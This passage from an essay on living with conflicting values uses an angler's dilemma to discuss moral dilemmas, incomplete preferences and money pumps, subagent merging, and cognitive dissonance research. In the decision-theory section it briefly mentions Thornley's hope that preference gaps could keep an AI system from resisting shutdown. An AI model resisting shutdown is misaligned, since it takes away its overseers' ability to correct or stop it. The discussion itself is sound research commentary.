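He could improve the partition if, every January before the season opens, he read what biologists have found, decided whether and how to fish that year, and then stopped arguing with himself at the river. He would readily explain this to his daughter, and he would reconsider at once if she told him something new. This partition passes the test much better, provided his reasons in January are good. But both his values now guide the January decision, and on Saturdays he just follows the rule he set, so he is no longer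 compartmentalising. If he means the decision to settle the matter, he has integrated his values, but if he expects to face the same question every winter without settling it, he is living with an open conflict.

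## The case for leaving the conflict open

Some philosophers think that an angler who returns to the same question every January without expecting to settle it sees his situation more clearly than people who have got rid of the question, though he may just be indecisive. In their view, someone who revises his values until nothing clashes may discard a claim that still holds, and someone who keeps his values apart never has to notice what he gives up with each choice. They think that when two claims are both real, a person should consider both as he decides and continue to recognise the one he decided against.

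### Williams on what a right choice leaves behind

The best-known argument for this view comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", reprinted in *Problems of the Self*. Williams starts by comparing beliefs with desires. Suppose a man believes that a certain politician is a Conservative and that she became a minister in October 1964, then learns that no Conservative took office that month. The discovery weakens at least one of his beliefs, and he gives up whichever one he decides is false. Learning that two desires conflict needn't weaken either. A thirsty man in a comfortable chair may realise that he can't both fetch a drink and stay seated, but he wants each as much as before, and if he gets up he may still wish he were sitting down.

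Williams thinks that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone decides between two conflicting beliefs, the rejected one goes. If he is sorry to lose it, he must also have wanted it to be true, like a father who has to stop believing that his son survived a shipwreck.
2. When someone decides between two moral claims, the one he does not act on can persist. He may regret it, or try to make it up to the person he let down, even if he is convinced that he acted for the best.
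3. Such regret is not a defect. Decent people are often sorry to have broken a promise, even for a good reason, and this reassures us that they take promises seriously.
4. The regret involves the thought that he failed to do something he ought to have done. A person might hate causing pain whatever his moral views, but he would hardly regret a broken promise unless he thought that promises matter.
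5. So in some conflicts both claims apply, and choosing rightly between them does not cancel the other.

Williams's extreme case is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play kills his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon were sure he had chosen the better course, Williams says, only "a glib moralist" would call him irrational for lying awake afterwards.

Critics can accept the sleepless nights and still reject the conclusion. In an example that Williams himself later made famous, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. He will feel terrible, and we would be uneasy if he didn't, yet he has broken no obligation. Regret can therefore be fitting when someone has contributed to something dreadful, even if they have no unmet duty. Nair (2015), in the Routledge encyclopedia, sets out a stricter version of the argument, based on guilt rather than regret.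 It holds that guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted otherwise, and that in some hard cases guilt is appropriate whatever the person does, which makes those cases genuine dilemmas. But anyone who doubts that both choices are wrong will also doubt that guilt is appropriate whichever one the person makes.

Opponents of the idea that there are genuine moral dilemmas include Sayre-McCord (2013), whose *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* defines them as situations in which whatever someone does is wrong and a fair ground for blame or guilt. Lane (2025) also rejects such cases in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*. *How Should One Feel?* (2002) defends the more surprising thesis that a truly admirable person would not feel guilt, remorse or regret after a dilemma.

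Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, agrees with Williams about moral conflict but thinks Williams never explained when a defeated reason still binds. Fives separates reasons that are merely defeated from those that are also cancelled. If lying to a murderer at the door is the only way to save his victim, the reason to be honest is cancelled, and the liar has nothing to regret. If someone has to lie to a person who deserves the truth, the reason is defeated but still binding. A promise to meet a friend likewise still binds a woman who misses the meeting to help at an accident, because the friend has not released her from it.

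This is a firmer basis for the argument than regret, since the friend can fairly expect an explanation whatever the woman feels. The explanation can be simple. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane point out in *Moral Dilemmas*, a survey of the psychology, that someone who agonised over missing a coffee to help a collapsed child would have lost all sense of proportion. A critic could still say that the promise has lapsed and been replaced by a smaller duty to explain. That difference hardly matters to someone working out how to live with a conflict, because either way she still has something to do after choosing rightly.

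### Each, but not both

Many philosophers had ruled out real moral conflicts because they seemed to lead to a contradiction. Williams sets out the reasoning for any two actions, *a* and *b*:

1. I ought to do *a*.
2. I ought to do *b*.
3. I cannot do both *a* and *b*.
4. From 1 and 2, I ought to do both *a* and *b*.
5. From 3, because "ought" implies "can", it is not the case that I ought to do both *a* and *b*.

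Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, and the usual response is to give up line 1 or line 2. Williams instead rejects the step to line 4, which he calls the agglomeration principle. Tom may want to marry Susan and also want to marry Joan, without wanting to marry both. Williams admits this doesn't prove that "ought" works like "want". But he thinks the principle is not self-evident, and that we should be willing to drop it if doing so gives us a more realistic picture of moral thought.

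Williams also gives reasons to doubt both of the other strategies. R. M. Hare held that someone who faces a conflict should modify the principles that produced it, as an integrationist would. Williams accepts that people sometimes learn that a principle was too simple. But they may instead learn to avoid such situations, and that lesson makes sense only if both claims apply there. Someone who is tired of frustration can try to want fewer things, but he can't escape a moral conflict the same way, by deciding to ignore a claim he admits is moral. This counts against the angler who signs petitions on Wednesday and keeps the trout out of his mind on Saturday, because he has already accepted the claim he is ignoring.

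### Calhoun on belonging to two communities

Williams was mainly concerned with single decisions, whereas Cheshire Calhoun considers whole ways of life. She criticises the ideal of wholeheartedness, using the example of the philosopher María Lugones, who was Latina and a lesbian. Lugones valued both a Hispanic way of life that regarded lesbianism as an abomination and a lesbian community in which Hispanic culture had no central place. To become wholehearted, she would have had to identify with one and disown the other. This would have made her more unified, but only by accepting one community's low opinion of something she had good reason to value. Calhoun concludes that wholeheartedness can undermine the integrity of someone in such a position.

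In *Pilgrimages/Peregrinajes*, Lugones (2003) neither integrates being Latina and being a lesbian nor keeps them apart by being Latina with her family and a lesbian among activists. She moves between Spanish and English within a sentence, and she accuses both Latino nationalists and the American lesbian movement of complacencies that make them collaborators, whether or not they mean to be.

A follower of Frankfurt could reply that Lugones's values did not conflict. Lugones could wholeheartedly love both Hispanic culture and women while rejecting the prejudices of both communities. Her trouble would then lie in the communities, not in her will. This reply is partly right, since the two loyalties could be compatible in a different society. But a way of life consists largely of particular people, so one cannot simply remove its objectionable features. If her aunts would not have her partner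 at the table, she could not share their Christmas without leaving her partner at home.

Pianalto (2012), in *Integrity and Struggle*, distinguishes psychological integrity, which is inner harmony, from practical integrity, which is staying true to one's commitments in deliberation and action, however much inner conflict remains. A recovering addict who still feels the urge to use may have a great deal of practical integrity. Lugones is a harder case, though, because she had not disowned either of her loyalties, as the addict has disowned his urge.

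### Marino on coherence with many values

Patricia Marino argues that someone can keep several basic values and still be coherent, unless coherence is defined too demandingly. According to *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2015 book of that name, she rejects "rich coherence", which requires principles to form a unified system. In her view, the case for it assumes that we do not have many basic values. Marino (2018) starts instead from the idea that people value benevolence, justice, liberty and fidelity, which can conflict. Coherence then requires principled compromises between them, and consistency from one case to the next. *Stephen Holland's review of Patricia Marino's Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World* gives the rule that one's judgement should differ between two cases if and only if they differ in some morally relevant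 way.

Someone who leaves the conflict open must still justify deciding differently in different cases. An angler who fishes one Saturday and stays at home the next has to point to a difference between the two days, such as a visit from his brother or water so warm that a released trout would have struggled to recover. His mood would not count as one. After some years he would have a fairly detailed set of priorities and be closer to integration than he might have expected. But he would not have concluded that the losing value had no force, and a new kind of case could still leave him stuck.

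Marino accepts that two people who order their values differently may each be justified by their own standards, and that reasoning cannot then determine which of them is right. Rawls's method led to the same result with the vegetarian and the trout guide, so this weakness is not unique to having many values.

### Acting well while divided

In *The Moral Virtue of Doublemindedness*, Donald Beggs says he thinks people can develop a settled ability to decide well when their values conflict. Someone exercising this ability has deliberated conscientiously about the conflict without resolving it, and acts anyway. She expects and feels a moral loss, perhaps because she has harmed someone innocent, but the experience leaves her more stable as an agent, or at least no less stable. She differs from an ambivalent person, who keeps changing his mind about which considerations matter, and from an insensitive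 one, who no longer feels their force.

Beggs's example is Hamlet, who says that he must be cruel to his mother "only to be kind" but does not pretend that his cruelty has turned into kindness. Beggs takes this reading from Michael Walzer and admits that Hamlet, who hesitates over nearly everything else, has the virtue only in part.

The fourth mark is the doubtful one. Beggs argues that if repeated conflicts have not worn down a person's conscientiousness, they will help make her steadier. That may be true, but it describes only the people who came through well. A nurse who has made hard choices for twenty years may be steadier than she was, while a colleague who made the same choices left after three years. Beggs puts the burden of proof on those who deny that conflict can strengthen people. He is entitled to say that it can, but he does not show how often it does.

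He also argues that a doubleminded person can be wholehearted, because she can be satisfied that she did her best while regretting the harm. This is compatible with Frankfurt's view only if being satisfied with a decision is enough for wholeheartedness. Frankfurt wanted people to settle which desires they endorse, and the doubleminded person endorses both of her conflicting desires.

Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, questions the ideal of an undivided mind. He finds that inner conflict has a mostly accidental connection to the impaired agency and worse lives that philosophers have blamed on it. Following a suggestion by David Velleman, he argues that the trouble usually comes from how people respond to their ambivalence. A mother who is both glad and sorry that her son is leaving home can still drive him to the station. She gets into difficulty if she decides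 that a good mother would feel only one of these things and tries to suppress the other. Brunning adds that a mind without conflict may be rigid or impoverished, and that mixed feelings are sometimes the fitting response to a situation with both good and bad sides.

Brunning concedes that one kind of ambivalence is harmful. "Obstructive ambivalence" distorts a person's ability to be moved by her desires and so to make decisions. It is seldom reasonable, it leaves her dissatisfied, and thinking harder does not readily remove it. He also redefines "integration" as the capacity to tolerate difficult states of mind and to avoid being passive as one's mind changes. Anyone living with an open conflict needs much of that capacity. But his criticisms also help people who compartmentalise. He argues that deep emotions can arise in a compartmentalised mind, and he did not find a double life obviously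 compromised just because of how it was organised.

### The angler and his brother

Williams limited his argument to conflicts between two moral claims, so the angler's love of fishing would not be enough for it to apply to him. But if he had promised a day on the river to his brother, who is recovering from an operation, his duty to keep the promise would conflict with his duty not to hurt the trout. This conflict comes from how the world happens to be, since if trout felt nothing, he could keep his promise without hurting anything.

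He decides to go. An angler who compartmentalises might keep the same promise and catch the same fish without thinking about their pain until somebody mentioned it. This angler considered it when deciding, and it affects how he fishes. He uses a barbless hook, stops after two trout and kills them at once. If a child asks whether the hook hurts, he says it probably does, and that he came for his brother's sake. Unlike a weak-willed angler, who would say he ought to be at home, he thinks he was right to come but wishes it had not involved hurting fish. Fives quotes Williams's later account of this attitude, in which a person wishes things had been otherwise but not necessarily that he had acted otherwise.

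The angler owes something whichever way he decides. If he had stayed at home, he would have owed his brother an apology and another outing. He went fishing and killed two trout, which he can neither apologise to nor compensate. Williams allows that sometimes a person can only regret what he did, and that sometimes the impulse he set aside finds a new object. The angler might, for example, spend a weekend clearing silt from a spawning stream. He would do this because he thinks he has something to make up for, which he would be denying if he pointed to his licence fee instead.

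### Objections to living this way

A person can know that both claims are real and still not know what to do. Williams points out that someone who asks a friend "what ought I to do?" may be told to go to the pictures and give morality a rest. That is bad moral advice, but it does answer the question, so deciding what to do must be different from discovering which moral claim was true. This explains how a person can decide without dismissing either claim, but not which way he should decide. W. A. Hart, whom Beggs quotes, is more helpful. He observes that the choice is rarely all or nothing, because a person can do one thing while showing a proper awareness of the other claim, or while making amends for it. The barbless hook and the early finish are examples. Together with Marino's rule about like cases, this gives the angler a fair amount of guidance, though less than a strict ranking would.

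Sometimes the reasons on each side are equally weighty even after careful thought, and then any choice may look arbitrary. Beggs replies that it can't be irrational to take one option when nobody can point to a better option or a better way of deliberating. This is convincing for a single choice. Whether a series of such choices could leave someone with incomplete preferences worse off is a separate question.

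Open conflict is also tiring. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane review studies in which serious moral conflicts made people slower to answer, less confident and more distressed. In one, by Krosch and colleagues, the more participants endorsed the values behind the option they had rejected, the harder they found the choice and the more they expected to worry that they had been wrong. These studies mostly used imaginary cases and cannot show how people cope over years, but they suggest that the strain comes from caring about both sides, which is what defines open conflict.

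Defenders answer that people can learn to live with the strain. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Solace for Unwitting and Unwilling Wrongdoers* observes that friends often try to talk a person in this position out of feeling responsible at all, while the person may treat an unavoidable wrong as if it had been avoidable. It recommends a kind of moral repair that restores her sense of integrity without taking away her anguish, because the anguish expresses what she values. This advice is sensible after one terrible decision, but harder to follow for the doctors in Tuvida's *Moral Regret* (2026), who had too few intensive-care beds during the Covid pandemic. The angler has it much easier, since he can think the matter through in January and mostly leave it alone until the next year. Open conflict probably persists best when the decision seldom comes up. It should do better on endorsement, because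 a person who already sees both claims has little left to discover about how he lives.

The last worry is that people will call a conflict irresolvable because they are tired of thinking about it. Beggs excludes this by definition, since doublemindedness requires conscientious deliberation first, but people are poor judges of their own conscientiousness. Brunning, following Marino, notes that ordinary and intractable conflicts feel the same. So the angler can't infer from feeling torn that his conflict is permanent. He has to try the alternatives, for instance by finding out whether his brother would be just as happy walking by the river with binoculars.

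Regret can also become an excuse. In Lewis Carroll's "The Walrus and the Carpenter", the Walrus weeps for the oysters while he sorts out the largest ones to eat. The angler could come to enjoy thinking of himself as someone who cares about trout, so he should check whether caring ever changes what he does. If he has weighed his concern for the trout against his sport every Saturday for ten years and gone fishing every time, he probably decided long ago that the sport matters more to him.

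## Whether divided values can be exploited or tend to merge

An angler may have good reasons to fish one Saturday and stay at home the next, but choices that each seem reasonable can together leave a person worse off by his own standards. People who favour integration treat this as a practical argument against every kind of divided mind, while their opponents think it counts against only some kinds.

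The usual illustration of exploitation is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A, trades it for C, and then trades C for B. A dealer now offers her A in exchange for B and a small fee. She accepts because she prefers A to B, and ends up with A again but less money. Gustafsson counts such a case against her preferences only if she knew in advance what choices she would face and still paid for something she could have kept for free. If she didn't know, she might have lost money just because she was badly informed.

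### A pound on Wednesday and a pound on Saturday

A person with divided values can lose money by swapping just two things back and forth. Suppose that on Wednesday, after signing a petition, the angler pays £1 to exchange his fishing permit for a birdwatching permit. On Saturday he sees the river and pays £1 to change it back. If he does this every week, he loses £104 a year and still has the permit he began with. This happens because a different value guides him in each setting, even though his preferences are never circular at any one time.

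He loses the money because on Wednesday he doesn't think about Saturday. If he did, he could keep his pound, or pay extra for a permit that nobody would change back, much as Parfit's nobleman tried to bind his older self. So people can be exploited this way if they compartmentalise, not simply because their values conflict. Even people who compartmentalise are hard to exploit in practice, because the clerk who sells the permits has to deal with them in both settings without their noticing, and most anglers would notice by about the third week. They are more likely to lose money without anyone trying to exploit them, like a man who loses far more than £2 by selling his rods cheaply out of guilt every November and buying new ones in April.

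The angler might deny that he has lost anything. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that an agent can care about its actions and the whole history of events, not just about what it ends up owning. If he likes being a birdwatcher on weekdays and a fisherman on Saturdays, £2 is the price of being both. But he can't say this if he wanted on Wednesday to give up fishing for good.

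### Preferences with gaps

Someone who keeps both values in view has a different problem. He may be unable to compare two options. Economists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, he either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, assumes completeness. It gives every outcome a single number and recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The economist Robert Aumann, quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms.

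A small improvement to one of two options can show whether someone is indifferent between them or has a gap in their preferences. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone who could become a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling, and who has no precise way of trading pay against fulfilment. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar a year for the lawyer would make her prefer law, so if it doesn't, she has a gap. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that such arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

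But gaps in someone's preferences can leave him worse off if he isn't paying attention. Suppose the angler has no preference between a day's fishing and a day clearing silt from the spawning stream, whether or not the fishing comes with a packed lunch. He starts with the fishing and the lunch, and agrees to swap them for clearing silt. He then agrees to swap clearing silt for fishing without lunch, which leaves him with his original day minus the lunch. Unlike the woman with circular preferences, though, he could have refused either swap without acting against any preference.

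### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that avoids this loss by keeping what it has unless a change is better by at least one of its values and worse by none. Wentworth compares it to a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. If one member cares only about having pepperoni on the pizza and another only about having mushrooms, the committee won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or the reverse.

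A dealer cannot take money from this committee through a series of trades, because each trade it accepts leaves every member at least as well off as before. If both members care about money, a series of trades that brought back the original pizza minus a fee would leave both worse off, so one of them would have vetoed a trade along the way. An angler who followed this rule would keep the same permit all week.

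Wentworth argues that such a committee, if it has enough members, can reproduce any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. The model is therefore very general, so fitting it to a person's choices does not show that the person really has separate parts.

The committee's decisions also depend on where it starts. If the angler's father had left him a birdwatching permit instead of a fishing permit, he would have kept that one, just because he already had it.

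### Why the committee might merge

Nate Soares, an AI researcher, persuaded Wentworth that such a committee misses out on gains its members could have had. In Soares (2023), *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets and optimization*, Alice and Bob know that they will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes any trade that costs them money, they will reject either offer. If they agree beforehand to accept either, both expect to be much richer.

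To see how this could work in one person, suppose the angler's present life scores 2 by his love of fishing and 2 by his concern for animals. His club is about to offer him one of two equally likely posts, either running its competitions or serving as warden of a stretch of water where nobody may fish.

| Choice | Fishing | Animals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as he is | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Run the competitions | 5 | 1 | 6 |
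| Become warden | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Agree in advance to take whichever post comes | 3 on average | 3 on average | 6 |

Each post is worse than his present life by one of his values, so under the veto rule he will refuse it and stay at (2, 2). But if he commits to accepting either post before he knows which it will be, his expected score is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 by both values, which is better than 2.

He then acts as though he were maximising the sum of the two scores. The values need not count equally, since any weighting that gives fishing between a quarter and three quarters of the total would lead him to accept both posts. More generally, it follows from geometry that when an agent can let chance choose between plans, any plan it cannot improve by one value without doing worse by another maximises some weighted sum of its values.

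*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates the argument with two people sharing a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can be stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They could agree to give up these vetoes, but David would be worse off if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni came up much more often than chances to get anchovy. They therefore decide at random, in advance, whether to give up each veto, with the odds set so that they have anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes have pepperoni instead of mushroom.

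Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an agreement is available wherever preferences have the kind of gap a small improvement reveals, and that an agent has nothing left to gain only when it maximises a single utility function. If they are right, a divided agent has a reason to merge its values that doesn't depend on Korsgaard's view of agency or Dworkin's view of moral truth. The merged agent has settled a rate of exchange between its values but, unlike in value systematisation, hasn't replaced them with a simpler value.

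Wentworth and Lorell call their argument an intuitive sketch and list several weak points. The members must agree about how likely each offer is. In the simple version, the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, though Wentworth and Lorell note that this foresight might come from a designer or from evolution instead. Many contracts are usually possible, so negotiations could break down.

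A single person probably finds some of this easier than a committee does, because he has only one set of expectations about what the club will offer. But he has no court to enforce the agreement, so if the club makes him warden, only his own resolve will keep him from fishing. Someone who compartmentalises can't make the agreement, because he would have to think about both values together to see that it is worthwhile. He can lose money to the clerk on Saturdays and also miss the gains from merging.

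### Planning ahead without merging

Expected utility theorists often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent who doesn't maximise a single utility function will do worse by its own standards than it could have. But the best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes completeness, so it cannot show that an agent with gaps in its preferences must do worse by its own standards.

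In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid the losses by planning ahead. It should rule out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its values and better by at least one, and choose freely among the rest. The agent then never settles for something worse than an option it has already passed up. Once the angler had given up fishing with lunch, he would refuse fishing without it. The rule also stops him missing gains. If he knew he could swap fishing for silt and then silt for fishing with a better lunch, he would not settle for the original lunch, whereas the committee would veto the first swap and never reach the second.

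Wentworth answered that agents seldom know what offers are coming. Thornley replied that an agent can treat its uncertain future as a gamble and compare gambles instead of outcomes. Before the club writes to him, the angler has four plans. Refusing both posts scores 2 on each value, and accepting either averages 3 on each. Accepting only the fishing post averages 3.5 for his sport and 1.5 for the trout, and accepting only the warden's post reverses those scores. Thornley's rule excludes only refusing both. The angler can choose any of the other plans and keep to it without deciding how much trout matter compared with his sport.

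Petersen (2023) proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent with incomplete preferences can, with a suitable planning rule, avoid every sure loss and never pass up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. This answers the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to bad strategies. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against circular preferences.

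Wentworth objected that an agent that picks a plan and keeps to it then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so it has merely done all its merging at the start. Petersen distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it does choose. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay.

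Petersen seems right about the mule, which has one choice to make. Wentworth's objection is stronger when an agent plans many choices at once. Suppose the club will offer the angler a one-year post in each of the next two years, with the same odds each time. He plans to accept only the fishing post in the first year and only the warden's in the second. By each value, he expects a total of 5 over the two years, but he would expect 6 if he planned to accept whichever post he was offered. Thornley's rule therefore rules out his plan once he considers both years together. The more choices he plans together, the more closely his behaviour has to fit a single weighting.

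Petersen shows that unplanned choices don't close an agent's gaps if they involve only options it already knew about. If new options appear, some gaps may close, but Petersen puts a limit on how many. The limit depends on the assumption that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. The angler can't rely on this limit because his scores violate the assumption. A life that scored 5 by both values would be better than both his present life and running the competitions, but he still can't compare those two with each other.

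An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences, because if they changed it would stop pursuing what it now wants. Thornley also admits that it has no such reason to protect a gap. If it came to prefer one of two options it can't now compare, it would only do something it doesn't mind doing now. Thornley calls this a serious limitation, having hoped that such gaps could keep an AI system from resisting shutdown. In a person, a gap might close through habit. After taking the fishing post three times, the angler may have come to prefer it.

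### Whether an average is worth having

The case for merging relies on averages, but neither post gives the angler a life that scores 3 by both values. Once the club writes to him, he has to choose between his present life and one particular post, and he didn't prefer either post to the life he had.

Lederman turns this into a general principle, Negative Dominance, which holds that someone should prefer one gamble to another only if they prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. Lederman's example is a shopper offered a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. She either gains four apples and loses two oranges, or gains four oranges and loses two apples. On average she would gain one of each, but she doesn't prefer either outcome to what she already has.

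Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the axiom of Independence if preferences have enough gaps. Under Independence, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each with the same chance of some third gamble. Lederman gives up Independence and constructs a consistent theory without it. If Lederman is right, the angler need not prefer the agreement to his present life, so Wentworth and Lorell can't rely on that preference to push him towards merging.

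Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They imagine someone choosing between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday, and an even chance of a job with either $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse for both pay and holiday. She could sensibly prefer the first job to the gamble even though she doesn't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. In their view, following Negative Dominance means caring about overall rankings instead of the pay and holidays that the rankings are based on.

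This is convincing for pay and holidays, and more so if the choice comes up often. If the club offered the angler a new one-week post every week, by the end of the year he would have averaged about 3 a week by each value. But a single post for life would never average out. His concern for animals gives him little reason to be pleased that he might have become a warden if he is going to spend thirty years organising competitions.

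He might also care about balance. With both posts open to him, at least one scores higher than staying at (2, 2) under any weighting of the two values. But a man who wants to fish a little and harm few trout may like his present life because it is balanced, which a weighted sum leaves out. He could add balance as a third value, but that would mean the two original scores never fully captured what he cared about.

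### Where the weights come from

Even if merging leaves him better off, he might not approve of the values he ends up with. Adding the scores equally is arbitrary, because there is no natural unit for measuring his love of fishing against his concern for animals. If he doubles every score for animals, his present life totals 6, the fishing post 7 and the warden's post 11. The posts no longer tie, though nothing he cares about has changed.

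Soares accepts that the parties can't settle the terms from the scores alone and also need some idea of what is fair. One suggestion is that each should get halfway between its best and worst deals, which doesn't depend on the units. For the angler, halfway is a score of 3 by each value, the same as his agreement gives him. But the halfway point would change if a friend offered him a better fishing post, even if he had no intention of taking it.

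Other people can also supply the weights without meaning to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting human preferences to train AI systems, which makes people choose between two alternatives even when they find them incomparable. Forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than rational. A system trained on the answers could also learn to trade values off at a rate that none of those people had.

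The angler's weights would depend partly on his past. If he had already been fishing most weekends and started at (4, 1), an average of 3 by each value would be a loss for his fishing, so under the veto rule he would reject the agreement and need one that left more room for fishing. He might reasonably ask why the trout should get less because he had caught so many before he started thinking about it.

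## Whether people revise their values when shown a conflict, and whether the change lasts

The angler might accept every argument about what a divided agent could gain by merging its values and still go on as before. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied what people do when they notice that they have contradicted themselves. In a few cases they have checked months later whether any change lasted.

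Much of this work grew out of Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. In this theory, the discomfort from a thought, such as the memory of having told a lie, depends on D/(D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with it and C is the total weight of those that fit. A large reward gives a man a good reason for lying, which makes C large and the discomfort small. A man who lied for almost nothing has no such reason, so Festinger expected him to be the one who changes his mind. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* explains that reinforcement theory, then a leading account of behaviour, predicted the opposite.

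### A dollar for a lie

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the idea on 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, and another half hour giving square pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then pretended that an assistant had let him down, and offered some of the students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for him, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what any student had received asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

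The students had told a lie, and those with the weakest excuse came to believe it was closer to the truth. The students didn't revise their values or their conduct. The angler would be making the same kind of change if he decided, on the drive home, that the trout hadn't really struggled.

Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded the results of 11 students, seven of them from the one-dollar group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was boring, and another had asked for her phone number so he could explain. These three dealt with the inconsistency by telling the truth, or trying to. Leaving them out makes changing one's opinion look more common than it was.

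### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write an essay supporting a position they opposed, and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. Students who felt free to refuse should feel more responsible for what they wrote, and so change their minds more. In a well-known 1983 version, Croyle and Cooper found a very large effect with only ten students in each group.

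In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment, with improvements, in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. In nearly all the laboratories, the essay argued for higher tuition fees. Most students had given their opinion at least a week earlier, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour). A third group wrote about other policies the university might look into.

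| Group | Opinion before | Average change | How conflicted they felt (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for higher fees, reminded they could refuse | 1.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for higher fees, simply told to write | 1.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies | 1.62 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Arguing for higher fees moved students' opinions a little. The reminder had no detectable effect on their opinions, although the students who received it did feel freer to refuse. The average student was still firmly opposed to higher fees afterwards, at about 2.6 out of 9.

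Students who argued for higher fees against their own view felt more conflicted, as the theory predicts. But among those reminded that they could refuse, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to higher fees. If discomfort drives people to change their minds, one would expect the reverse. Perhaps the students with the strongest views felt worst about the essay and were also the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues also mention that students may have persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments. That wouldn't explain the discomfort, but the discomfort may have had little to do with the change.

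The result started an argument about whether the test was fair. Students in the low-choice group, who were simply told to write, still rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, so they may have felt responsible too. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student had felt instead of by group. Among those who argued for higher fees, only the ones who had felt free moved towards that position. In reply, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, pointed out that this is a correlation. A student who detests higher fees may both feel pushed into writing the essay and keep the same view afterwards. They also found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, and all nine had counted as support for the theory.

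The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend cognitive dissonance theory in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They argue that Croyle and Cooper's study was a poor choice to repeat because only one of its two experiments had found the effect. They also cite research in which GPT-4o changed its attitudes to match its behaviour, and did so more when it had a choice. They think this may be the best proof that humans do the same. That seems weak, since the model's training data probably included many descriptions of the theory. They argue more convincingly that thousands of experiments support the theory in other ways. In one from 1975, Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God became surer afterwards that he was.

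The literature is large, but its studies tend to be small. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 earlier studies that used the essay method and found an average of about 17 people in each group. A simple comparison needs about 86 to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. They do not claim to have refuted the theory, but they have shown that one of its main supports is unreliable. The students also gave their final opinions straight after the essay, so even the change that did occur may have disappeared within days.

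### Freedom, equality and civil rights

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people about their values directly, and he followed them for much longer. His survey listed 18 "terminal" values, or ends worth living for, such as freedom, equality and happiness. In the late 1960s he had students at Michigan State University put them in order of importance and guess how their fellow students had ranked them. He then showed them the actual averages, with freedom at the top and equality eleventh, and suggested that students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. A further table broke the ranks down by students' views on civil rights:

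| View of civil rights | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, and had taken part in demonstrations | 6 | 5 |
| Sympathetic, but had not taken part | 1 | 11 |
| Not sympathetic | 2 | 17 |

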